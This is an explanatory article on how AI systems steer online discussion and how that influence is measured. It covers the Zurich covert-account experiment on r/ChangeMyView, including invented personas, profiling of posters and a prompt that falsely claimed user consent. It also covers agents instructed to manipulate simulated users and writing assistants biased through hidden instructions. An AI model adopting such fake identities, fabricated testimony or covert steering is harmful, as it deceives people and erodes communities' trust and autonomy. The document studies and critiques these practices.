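# How AI systems steer online discussion and how communities can constrain it

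## What does it mean for an AI system to steer a discussion?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system steers a discussion if it consistently pushes the topics, framing or outcome in some direction, compared with the same discussion without the system. AI systems now take part in forums, wiki talk pages, comment threads and organised group deliberations, where they write posts, help people write their own and summarise what a group has said. Much of this is done openly and is useful, but a system can steer a discussion whether its involvement is open or covert. In one covert case, researchers placed undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit.

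Most of these uses rely on a language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The model writes whole posts by repeating this prediction. Developers usually then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. A prompt is the text that the model receives when someone uses it. It typically begins with instructions from the operator (the person or organisation that sets up the system), followed by the material to respond to, such as the thread so far. Nobody else in the discussion sees the operator's instructions. An AI agent is a language model with added software that lets it act over many steps. It might read a thread, post a reply, check how many votes the reply got and use that to write the next one, without a person approving each step.

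### One thread, four channels

Suppose a town forum has a thread on closing Mill Lane, the street outside a primary school, to cars between eight and nine in the morning. Twenty people take part. Most of the parents like the idea, a baker on the lane worries about her deliveries, and several residents are undecided.

An AI system could join a discussion as a covert AI participant, which means that it writes an account's posts while the operator leads the other participants to believe the account belongs to a person. For example, a language model could write a post under the name and photograph of a woman who doesn't exist, saying that she has two children at the school and saw a near miss last week.

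The system could also work through a real person. Suppose the baker types that her flour arrives at a quarter past eight. Her writing assistant, a tool that suggests or rewrites text which she then posts under her own name, offers to finish the sentence by saying that she could ask for a later slot, since safety comes first. She may accept the suggestion. Even if she deletes it, she may still write about safety. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern among writers who felt in full control of their text.

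An AI facilitator, which openly guides a discussion by prompting, ordering or summarising contributions, can influence even people who don't read the comments. Suppose it posts a summary after sixty comments, with three sentences on child safety but only the phrase "some practical concerns" to cover deliveries and where displaced cars would go. Residents who arrive late read the summary and skip the comments.

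Finally, one operator could create synthetic consensus, an appearance of wide agreement produced by accounts that the operator controls. For example, nine new accounts might declare their support in a single evening, each in its own style. None of the posts contains much of an argument, but an undecided resident who counts the supporters would conclude that the neighbourhood has largely settled the matter.

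Members can at least answer the invented mother or ask her which day it was, but they never see the suggestion in the baker's text box, so they cannot answer it.

### Measuring the push

In each case the claim that the system steered the thread is a claim about a difference, which a short formula makes exact:

Δ = E[Y | AI present] − E[Y | AI absent]

Y is the outcome recorded when each thread ends, here the share of participants who back the proposal. E is the expected value, in practice the average over many threads. The vertical bar means "given that", so the first term is the average outcome in threads with the AI system and the second is the average in threads without it. Δ (delta) is the difference between them.

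Suppose the forum hosts 200 threads on similar local proposals, and a coin toss decides whether the system takes part in each one. On average, 58 per cent of participants end up backing the proposal in threads with the system, compared with 50 per cent in threads without it. Then Δ = 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08, or eight percentage points, which is between one and two people in a thread of twenty. Nobody can calculate Δ for the Mill Lane thread alone, because it happens only once, either with the system or without it.

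The coin toss matters because letting the operator choose the threads could distort the result. The operator might send its accounts only to threads where 60 per cent would have said yes anyway, and raise support there to 62. Comparing those threads with the rest, at 50 per cent, would show a gap of twelve percentage points, only two of them caused by the AI system. A comparison group, made up of threads randomly left without the system, removes this error.

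"AI absent" also needs a definition. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* with recommender systems, the software that selects what users of a platform see. The absence of a recommender could mean a random selection, a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. On the town forum, it could mean silence in place of the AI post, or a human member making the same case. If support is 50 per cent after silence, 57 after a human post and 58 after the AI post, then Δ is eight points compared with silence and one point compared with the human post. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the effect of adding an advocate, and the second measures the effect of that advocate being a machine rather than a person.

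The result also depends on the choice of Y. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a study of charity allocation, found no significant change in how far groups agreed, but an exploratory analysis showed shifts of up to 5.5 percentage points in the share of money allocated to particular charities. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If a system adds ten points of support in threads leaning towards yes and removes ten in threads leaning towards no, and the two kinds are equally common, Δ is zero even though the system changed every thread.

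### Why a difference is not yet a wrong

Good arguments also produce a Δ. If a resident posts the county's accident records for Mill Lane and support rises by eight points, the discussion has worked as it should. An AI system that posted the same records under a plain label might produce the same rise. Δ shows that there was an influence and in which direction, but whether anyone should object depends on how the influence worked.

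Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which offers people reasons they can weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, emphasize concealment. They define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They argue that the deeper harm is to the person's autonomy, beyond any economic loss. Carroll and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction. In their account, a person who knows of the influence is persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not, while manipulation probably requires covertness.

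Concealment comes in degrees, however. People may not know that an AI system is operating, or they may know this but not how it selects its output or how its developers trained it. Carroll and colleagues leave open which kind of ignorance counts. The facilitator on the town forum is labeled as an AI system, but none of the residents knows what rule led it to give safety three sentences and deliveries half a sentence.

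A false identity can supply fake evidence, which anonymity alone does not. When an anonymous account argues for the closure, readers don't know who is behind it, but they can still check the arguments. The invented mother offers a fake eyewitness report from a parent, and residents who give weight to her story are reasoning sensibly from a false premise. The nine agreeing accounts also supply fake evidence, in their case about how many people hold a view. Both tactics fit the view of manipulation as trickery, one of three broad families into which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most theories of manipulation. The other two treat manipulation as pressure and as bypassing reason.

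Bypassing reason is the hardest of these to define. Taken literally, it means influence that involves no deliberation, which covers little besides subliminal messages and misses most of what people ordinarily call manipulation. A looser definition, any influence that is not rational argument, covers too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body are not obviously manipulative, even when viewers learn nothing new from them. An emotional post about a near miss is therefore not objectionable merely for being emotional, but it is objectionable if the feeling it stirs has no basis in fact, or if the author chose that feeling because it would stop residents from thinking about the deliveries.

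An AI system can steer thousands of discussions at once, which a single human advocate can rarely do. Suppose a system shifts support by only three percentage points. In a thread of twenty people, that is less than one person, and no moderator could notice it. Across 5,000 such threads with different participants, it is 3,000 people. A system with one set of instructions moves them all the same way, whereas human advocates disagree with each other, so much of their influence cancels out.

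Consent can make strong influence acceptable. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person asks a recommender to draw them towards mathematics. Similarly, a forum may vote to install a facilitator to keep threads on topic. A label alone does not make strong influence acceptable, because it informs people without giving them a say. A good outcome does not make up for missing consent either. Closing Mill Lane may well be the right decision, but most philosophers hold that manipulation can wrong someone even when it benefits them.

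Critics of the hidden-influence view include the philosopher Klenk, who argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation need not be concealed. He gives the example of a father who keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York. She sees exactly what he is doing, but feels guilty and cancels the trip. Concealment is not sufficient for manipulation either, since a patient may fail to notice a nurse who assists at an operation, even though the nurse is not manipulating anyone. The father's behavior is also a problem for the scheme of Carroll and colleagues, who would have to call it persuasion or coercion because the daughter knows of the influence, though it does not closely resemble either. Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, the manipulator disregards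 whether a method reveals any reason for the other person to do what the manipulator wants.

This change matters for online discussion because an operator who sets up an agent to use whatever wording wins votes is careless in Klenk's sense, even if every post carries an AI label. If Klenk is right, disclosure removes one common means of manipulation but leaves others in place. The guilt trip is a strong enough counterexample that being hidden should count as one objectionable feature among several, rather than as the test for manipulation.

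### Where the push comes from

The same Δ can have different origins. The simplest is an operator's instruction. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025), researchers told AI agents to lead simulated users towards worse decisions, and the agents responded with flattery, anxiety and reassurance. One user was debating whether to report unethical behaviour at work. The agent complimented his father to build rapport, and later used his love of Formula 1 and his dog to reassure him that its advice served his interests. Agents that followed a planned strategy scored lower on measures of detectable manipulation and gained more compliance. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is much better evidence of what agents write under such instructions than of how people would respond.

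A designer's choice can tilt discussions even if the designer has no view on the topic. If a summarising tool orders points by the number of people who made them, a good objection raised by only one person will come last in every thread, whatever the topic. Designers can't avoid making some choice of this kind. Bhat and colleagues point out that any writing assistant has to present some framings, examples or arguments rather than others.

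AI systems can also have tendencies that nobody chose, and Carroll and colleagues describe two ways these can arise in language models. Training text, including novels, contains plenty of manipulation, which a model may learn to imitate. Training on people's ratings also gives a model an incentive to win approval by any available means. Models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because raters preferred a confident tone. In the charity study, Parisi and colleagues traced part of the shift to a habit of restating outlying proposals, which made those proposals more prominent.

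The distinction between these last two origins changes over time, because a developer who learns of a tendency and ships the model unchanged has made a choice about it.

### Whether intent is needed

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat manipulation as intentional. They reason that people expect many unnoticed causes to shape their thinking, but don't expect someone to meddle with it. On this view, the operator of the nine accounts manipulates the town, but a summary that unintentionally plays down an objection does not.

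Carroll and colleagues disagree with them here. They want the concept of manipulation to include cases that no designer intended, because systems behave in ways their designers did not foresee. When they discuss intent, they mean whether the system itself can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They do not claim that such a system has a mind, and they insist that designers remain responsible. They leave undecided whether a definition should require even this thinner kind of intent. If it does not, a system that does something covert and harmful once, by chance, would count as a manipulator. But requiring intent means that somebody has to measure it, and there is no agreed way to do so.

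Under one proposal, by Ashton, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A facilitator that writes its summary and never learns how the residents voted fails the second condition. An agent that checks the votes after each post meets the first two. The proposal is difficult to apply because the other two conditions depend on what the model represents internally, which outsiders cannot readily inspect. A cruder test, based only on behaviour, is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. An account that switches from arguing about safety to arguing about house prices once the safety argument stops winning votes would pass.

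The definition of steering given at the start requires neither kind of intent. The word "consistently" excludes the one-off accident that worried Carroll and colleagues, and researchers can establish Δ with a comparison group without knowing what the operator intended. Intent still affects blame and the remedy. A moderator can ban an operator who gave a dishonest instruction, but a facilitator that shrinks minority objections in every thread has to be redesigned, and the people who installed it may be sincere in saying they never meant to favour anyone.

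## What did covert AI accounts do on r/ChangeMyView?

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran covert AI participants on r/ChangeMyView to find out how often a language model could change a real user's mind. The forum has almost four million users. They post opinions for others to argue against, and every direct reply must challenge at least one aspect of the opinion. If a reply shifts the poster's view, the poster awards its author a "delta" (Δ). This delta is one person's statement that an argument moved them, and is separate from the measured difference between discussions, which uses the same symbol. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI content.

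### How the accounts worked

The researchers described their method in a draft from 2025, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which they circulated without their names. Software first filtered out any post that called for knowledge of events after December 2023, because the models' training data did not reliably reach further. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing topic and reading difficulty between them:

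- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post's title and text.
- In the personalised condition, they also received a profile of the poster.
- In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

A separate language model profiled the poster by reading their last 100 posts and comments and guessing their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* (2025) reprinted the model's instructions. They listed clues to look for, such as regional slang, local sports teams and memories of college. They also included the false claim that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

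For each post, the system produced sixteen candidate replies. In the generic and personalised conditions, it used GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Another model then chose one reply through a knock-out tournament. A researcher checked that the chosen reply was not harmful, and one of the accounts posted it after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes and never less than ten. Without the delay, long replies would have appeared suspiciously fast.

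In many replies, the AI accounts posed as people who did not exist. The moderators' announcement, which the AI Incident Database republished as *META* (2025), lists a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In one comment, an account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, gave his age at the time and the woman's age, and described how the other victims had kept quiet. The researchers describe no step that required inventing a person, so the models may have produced these identities while drafting. But a researcher read every comment before it was posted, so the team let these stories through when it could have stopped them.

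### Counting the comments and the deltas

Press reports and the surviving archive give different comment totals. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or one for every thirteen comments. After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the accounts' comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) counts 1,532 comments in the archive, from 33 accounts, on 1,515 threads. It also reports that the experiment used 34 accounts, so the archive seems to be missing one entirely.

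Nobody has explained the missing 251 comments. Reddit had removed many of the accounts before the release, and some comments may have disappeared with them. The two totals may also count different sets of comments, since the archive covers five subreddits (Reddit's separate forums), not just r/ChangeMyView.

Jaidka and Ahmed cite public reports of six to twelve deltas per account. If all 34 accounts had earned at least six, the total would be at least 204, well above 137. The range therefore probably describes only the thirteen accounts that were still active when the moderators went public. Those thirteen would average between ten and eleven each if they had earned all 137 deltas.

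The draft is based on fewer cases than either total. The researchers wrote it while the experiment was still running. They started with 1,061 posts and discarded every one that had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

### Three to six times as persuasive as a human?

Of the replies to those 478 posts, 18.0 per cent earned a delta in the personalised condition, 16.8 per cent in the generic condition and 9.0 per cent in the community-aligned condition. The rate for human comments was 2.7 per cent. From these figures the researchers concluded that their accounts were between three and six times as persuasive as people. (The exact ratios run from 3.3 to 6.7. The published range fits a human rate rounded to 3 per cent.)

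The human rate covers only direct replies, since other comments in a thread may not be arguing with the poster. A human reply counted as a success if the poster gave a delta anywhere in the exchange that followed it, which favours the humans. In other respects the comparison favours the AI. The human figure averages over everyone who replied, including people who wrote one hurried sentence or arrived after the poster had stopped reading, whereas each AI reply had been chosen over fifteen other candidates and usually appeared early. The researchers report that their results held when they accounted for the timing of comments, but they give no figures for that analysis.

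They also compared their accounts with individual users, which is better evidence than the headline ratio and addresses the objection about careless commenters. The comparison covered users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, including a group of "experts" who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The personalised condition had a higher success rate than 98 per cent of the experts, and the community-aligned condition had a higher rate than 75 per cent of them.

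The discarded posts are a bigger weakness, because they make up 55 per cent of the total. People delete posts for many reasons, and embarrassment at losing an argument would bias the result in the opposite direction from irritation at the replies. The researchers do not state whether they applied the same exclusion to the human comments. If the three conditions were of equal size, the accounts earned about 70 deltas on the 478 posts. In the worst case, where they earned none on the other 583, their success rate over all 1,061 posts would still be 6.6 per cent, about two and a half times the human rate. The press totals imply a similar rate of 7.7 per cent, although nobody has shown that those totals count the same comments.

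Random assignment allows comparisons between the three AI conditions. Profiling the posters, the most intrusive part of the design, raised the success rate by only 1.2 percentage points over the generic condition, with a margin of error of five or six points on each figure. Training a model on the forum's winning comments roughly halved the rate.

The draft cannot show how much the accounts changed outcomes on the forum, because every post in the experiment received an AI reply, leaving no comparison group. Some posters who gave a delta to an AI account might have given one to a human member if the account had not replied. The experiment also had no overall political direction. Since the forum requires direct replies to oppose the poster, the accounts argued against whatever each poster believed. The researchers could have given the experiment a political direction just by choosing which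 posts to answer.

The draft has not been peer reviewed or published in a journal. Its figures show that the covert accounts earned deltas at a rate few human members matched, but the estimate of three to six times the human rate depends on choices outsiders have not been able to check.

### What the comments contained

Jaidka and Ahmed studied how the accounts argued by having a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, label each of the 1,532 comments according to written definitions. The labels cover references to identity, agreement and disagreement with the poster, claims to authority, and eight kinds of faulty reasoning from the psychology of judgement.

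Jaidka and Ahmed found identity content in 67.2 per cent of comments, a figure that combines two labels. "Identity adoption", in 42.9 per cent of comments, means that the account claimed an identity of its own. "Identity targeting", in 46.1 per cent, means that it referred to the identity of the person it was answering. The model seems to have applied the second label more broadly than this definition allows. In the examples the paper prints, the label appears on a comment that mentions teenagers in general and on another about American tourists. The 42.9 per cent figure is therefore the more useful measure of invented identities.

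Authority claims were even more common. External authority, such as a law or a research report, appeared in 74.8 per cent of comments, and experiential authority, a first-person claim to have lived through something, in 64.7 per cent. Only 3.9 per cent cited formal credentials. The personal experiences were invented. In one comment, an account arguing against rule by the educated claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts. Readers have no way to check such a claim, and they have little reason to try on a forum where people normally speak from experience.

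Disagreement appeared in 93.3 per cent of comments. The forum's rules account for much of this, although Jaidka and Ahmed treat it as a mark of the covert agents. A direct reply has to challenge the poster, and nearly every comment in the archive was the account's only one in its thread. Some form of agreement also appeared in 72.6 per cent of comments.

According to Jaidka and Ahmed, the accounts "inverted" the human pattern on every dimension. They report that in earlier research, most human counter-arguments on the forum made no claim to authority, those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources, and agreement and disagreement were about equally common. But those studies sampled other threads, and Jaidka and Ahmed call for a comparison with human comments from the same threads. The difference in authority claims is probably large enough to remain in such a comparison,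 but the difference in disagreement may not be, since the AI comments were also close to evenly split, with a ratio of agreement to disagreement of about 44 to 56.

The paper's abstract also overstates one finding. It lists confirmation bias first among the especially common reasoning errors, followed by representativeness (judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype) and availability (judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind). In the paper's table, availability is at 43.8 per cent and representativeness at 40.5, but confirmation bias is only fifth of the eight errors, at 24.4 per cent. Attribute substitution, which means replacing a hard question with an easier one, is at 40.4 per cent and should have been listed instead. The abstract also states that such triggers appear in "the large majority" of comments. That could be true of comments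 with at least one error of any kind, but the table doesn't include that figure, and no single error reaches half.

Some of the labels are more trustworthy than others. Two people checked 400 of the model's decisions about reasoning errors. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the model agreed with them at about 0.9. But Jaidka and Ahmed had already used the same 400 cases to improve the model's instructions, and they acknowledge that it could be less accurate on new comments. They also reviewed 100 cases for the identity labels and found no systematic errors. For the authority and disagreement labels, they relied on an earlier study that had tested the same scheme.

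The analysis cannot show which tactics worked, because the archive does not record which condition or model produced each comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the comments that earned deltas with those that didn't. The invented stories may have won the deltas, or plain arguments might have done equally well.

### How the experiment came to light

The moderators learned of the experiment on 17 March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them after it had ended. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, waited for its answer and told the community on 26 April.

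The researchers write in their draft that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, and take this as a sign that AI accounts could blend into online communities. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because some readers may have kept their suspicions to themselves. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that members could discuss the fake accounts under that post without breaking Rule 3, which suggests that members normally could not make such accusations in a thread.

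Reddit did somewhat better than the members. The list of accounts that the researchers gave the moderators included some that Reddit's administrators had already removed for violating the site's terms of service. Thirteen accounts were still active at the time of the announcement, so if there were 34 in total, Reddit had removed 21, or about three in five. But the company did not connect the accounts to each other, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that it had not known about the experiment until it was over. It is not publicly known which terms the accounts broke, so the removals may have had nothing to do with AI text. Other accounts kept posting, and the experiment ran to its planned end.

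### The dispute over consent

In their message to the moderators, the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule and apologised. They argued that the setting was ethical, because users of r/ChangeMyView ask for arguments against their own views, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They thought the subject was important enough to society to justify breaking the rule.

The first argument covers only part of what they did. Posters had asked for arguments, which an AI system can supply, but not for false testimony from an account posing as a rape survivor, or for a stranger to profile them from their old comments. The second argument has some force, because people who know they may be talking to a machine are likely to behave differently. But the researchers could have asked the moderators for permission without alerting the posters. The moderators say they would have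 refused, which explains why nobody asked but does not justify failing to ask.

According to 404 Media, the university's ethics committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" beforehand and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. The moderators say the committee had approved a study of arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

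In their complaint, the moderators asked the university to advise against publication, apologise publicly, review how it had approved the study and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. They pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), one moderator said the moderation team gladly helps researchers who approach it first.

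The committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that the committee would coordinate with communities before such studies in future. The committee could not prevent publication, and the university considered the study's insights important and its risks, including trauma, minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected that assessment and called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University was concerned about the forum and asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they did not.

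Gilbert's point is harder for the university to answer. Ethics reviewers usually weigh the risk to each participant, which may well have been small for someone who read one misleading comment. But the loss of trust affects every member, including those who never encountered one of the accounts.

Reddit banned the remaining accounts, and Lee said the company would send formal legal demands to the university and the research team. The university then said that it would investigate the incident in detail and that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish.

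### What current models can do

The three models used for the Zurich comments all date from 2024. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence on newer models, from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. Participants had agreed to take part in a study, but nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine. Researchers can therefore get consent without revealing which partners are AI, although they lose the natural setting the Zurich team wanted.

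In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Software randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a neutral chat with an AI system about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, were instructed to rely on information. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion compared with the neutral chat, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

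| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues coached them by letting them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

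When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Normally the systems wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across all the groups this number correlated closely with how much opinions moved. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were almost entirely unable to tell when a partner was making things up.

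This makes it uncertain how much of the advantage would carry over to a forum. The typical comment in the Zurich archive was 226 words long, but human members can also take their time and write at length. The accounts usually posted only once in a thread, and speed helps more in a live exchange than in a single reply. On a forum, speed mainly helps an operator by letting one system enter more threads.

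The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in opinion faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 of them re-rated the proposals. Among these people, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. The Zurich researchers reported no such follow-up, so nobody knows how many posters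 who gave a delta still held their new view a week later.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in the blog post *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI persuasion has not mattered outside studies so far. Participants in an experiment have agreed to pay attention, whereas most people ignore a stranger's message. In one campaign for the 2026 American midterm elections, only 1.7 per cent of the voters a chatbot texted replied. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted, but this is weak evidence because many other things affect an election. The argument about attention is better, but it applies least to a forum like r/ChangeMyView, where the posters had asked strangers to argue with them and stayed to read the replies.

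## Can a writing assistant change what people say and believe?

A writing assistant, unlike the covert accounts on r/ChangeMyView, works through real members, most of whom would sincerely say they meant what they posted. It may affect the discussion by changing what others read, and may also change the writer's own opinion.

### An assistant with a hidden instruction

Earlier work suggested that biased suggestions could affect film and restaurant reviews. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) extended this work to public issues in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, the assistant began to spell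 out a continuation in grey, which the writer could accept word by word with the tab key.

The suggestions favoured social media for about half of the assisted writers and opposed it for the others. The researchers biased the suggestions by placing a hidden instruction before the writer's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. At first the model went along with any writer who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. After that, 86 per cent of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side. Anyone who runs a writing assistant could bias it in the same way with two lines of text.

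Independent judges labelled every sentence the participants wrote. In the control group, 28 per cent of sentences argued that social media is good and 38 per cent that it is bad. Jakesch and colleagues report that writers with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely to argue that it is good, and that the critical assistant had a nearly identical effect in the other direction. These figures probably compare odds, because they come from a logistic regression. If so, the favourable assistant would have raised the share of sentences arguing that social media is good from 28 to about 44 per cent, which is well under double.

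In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. Attitudes shifted by an average of about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) in either direction. This is conventionally considered small, and is less than half the size of the shift in the writing.

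Part of the shift seems to come from paid participants pressing the tab key to finish sooner, since those who took under 160 seconds wrote the posts that leaned furthest towards the assistant's side. But those who took between four and six minutes also showed a clear shift, and on average participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestions.

Few people noticed the bias. When the assistant agreed with the writer, only 10 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent when it disagreed.

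### Static text, and warnings that did not work

Several of the same researchers followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, meaning they fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes both designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

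In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third had no assistant but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that hid the question about standardised testing among questions on unrelated topics.

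On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the assistant had attitudes nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group did. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the static list of arguments, which suggests that new information wasn't the whole explanation. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of writing, because people may also pay more attention to a suggestion that appears mid-sentence than to an item on a list.

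About 30 per cent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too. They were not a random group, because they chose to accept nothing. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that writers who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that happened here, the people who accepted nothing probably already leaned away from the AI's position, which would tend to hide a shift towards it rather than create the appearance of one.

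The second experiment measured opinions weeks in advance, so the researchers could track how far each person's views moved. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions now came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the American constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The opinions of people with an assistant again moved towards its side, while the control group's did not move. Roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

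The researchers had expected people to resist the bias once they knew about it. They warned some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "We told people before, and after, to be careful", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, and added that nothing had helped. The experiment spread 1,097 people over four topics and several conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but its results give communities no reason to rely on a notice beside the text box.

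Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the psychological cause. People may adjust their stated attitude to match what they have just written, or infer what they think from having written it. They may also recall the assistant's arguments more easily when they take the survey. None of these explanations requires the writer to trust the assistant, which may be why a warning about its bias had so little effect. A warning also doesn't show writers what they would have written without the assistant.

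### From having ideas to judging suggestions

*Reactive Writers* describes how people write with an opinionated assistant. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people immediately after they had used one, replaying a recording of each person's session during the interview. They also analysed 1,291 of the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues had logged in 2023, so that part of the work explains the original result but does not replicate it.

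Their account has three steps. First, the suggestion captures the writer's attention. One participant described pausing to compose the next thought when a sentence would appear: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Next, the writer decides whether to include the suggestion, usually accepting it if they roughly agree. A participant who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Finally, the writer rewords the idea or adds an example from their own life, but usually keeps its framing.

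A writer can freely and reasonably accept each suggestion and still end up with an essay about something they hadn't planned to discuss, because they don't choose which suggestions they see. Even rejected suggestions can affect what people write, since some participants wrote counter-arguments on topics they might never have raised otherwise.

The logs fit this account. Participants took on average about 31 per cent of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, which suggests that they spent much of the saved time reading suggestions. Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had roughly four times the odds of writing about it as those who saw none. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when Bhat and colleagues counted only words that participants typed themselves.

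Those odds probably overstate the assistant's effect. The assistant continued each writer's text, so someone who had already started writing about addiction would also receive more suggestions about it. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal. The differences between the randomly assigned groups are stronger evidence. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and people with either assistant covered a narrower range of topics than those who wrote alone.

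### What readers infer about the writer

Researchers built a bias into all of these assistants. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) instead tested three unmodified commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political proposals as a rating, as bullet points and as a full paragraph. One of the models then wrote a paragraph based on one of these three versions. Participants could edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23 per cent of the time. In 63 per cent of cases, they preferred the AI paragraph to their own.

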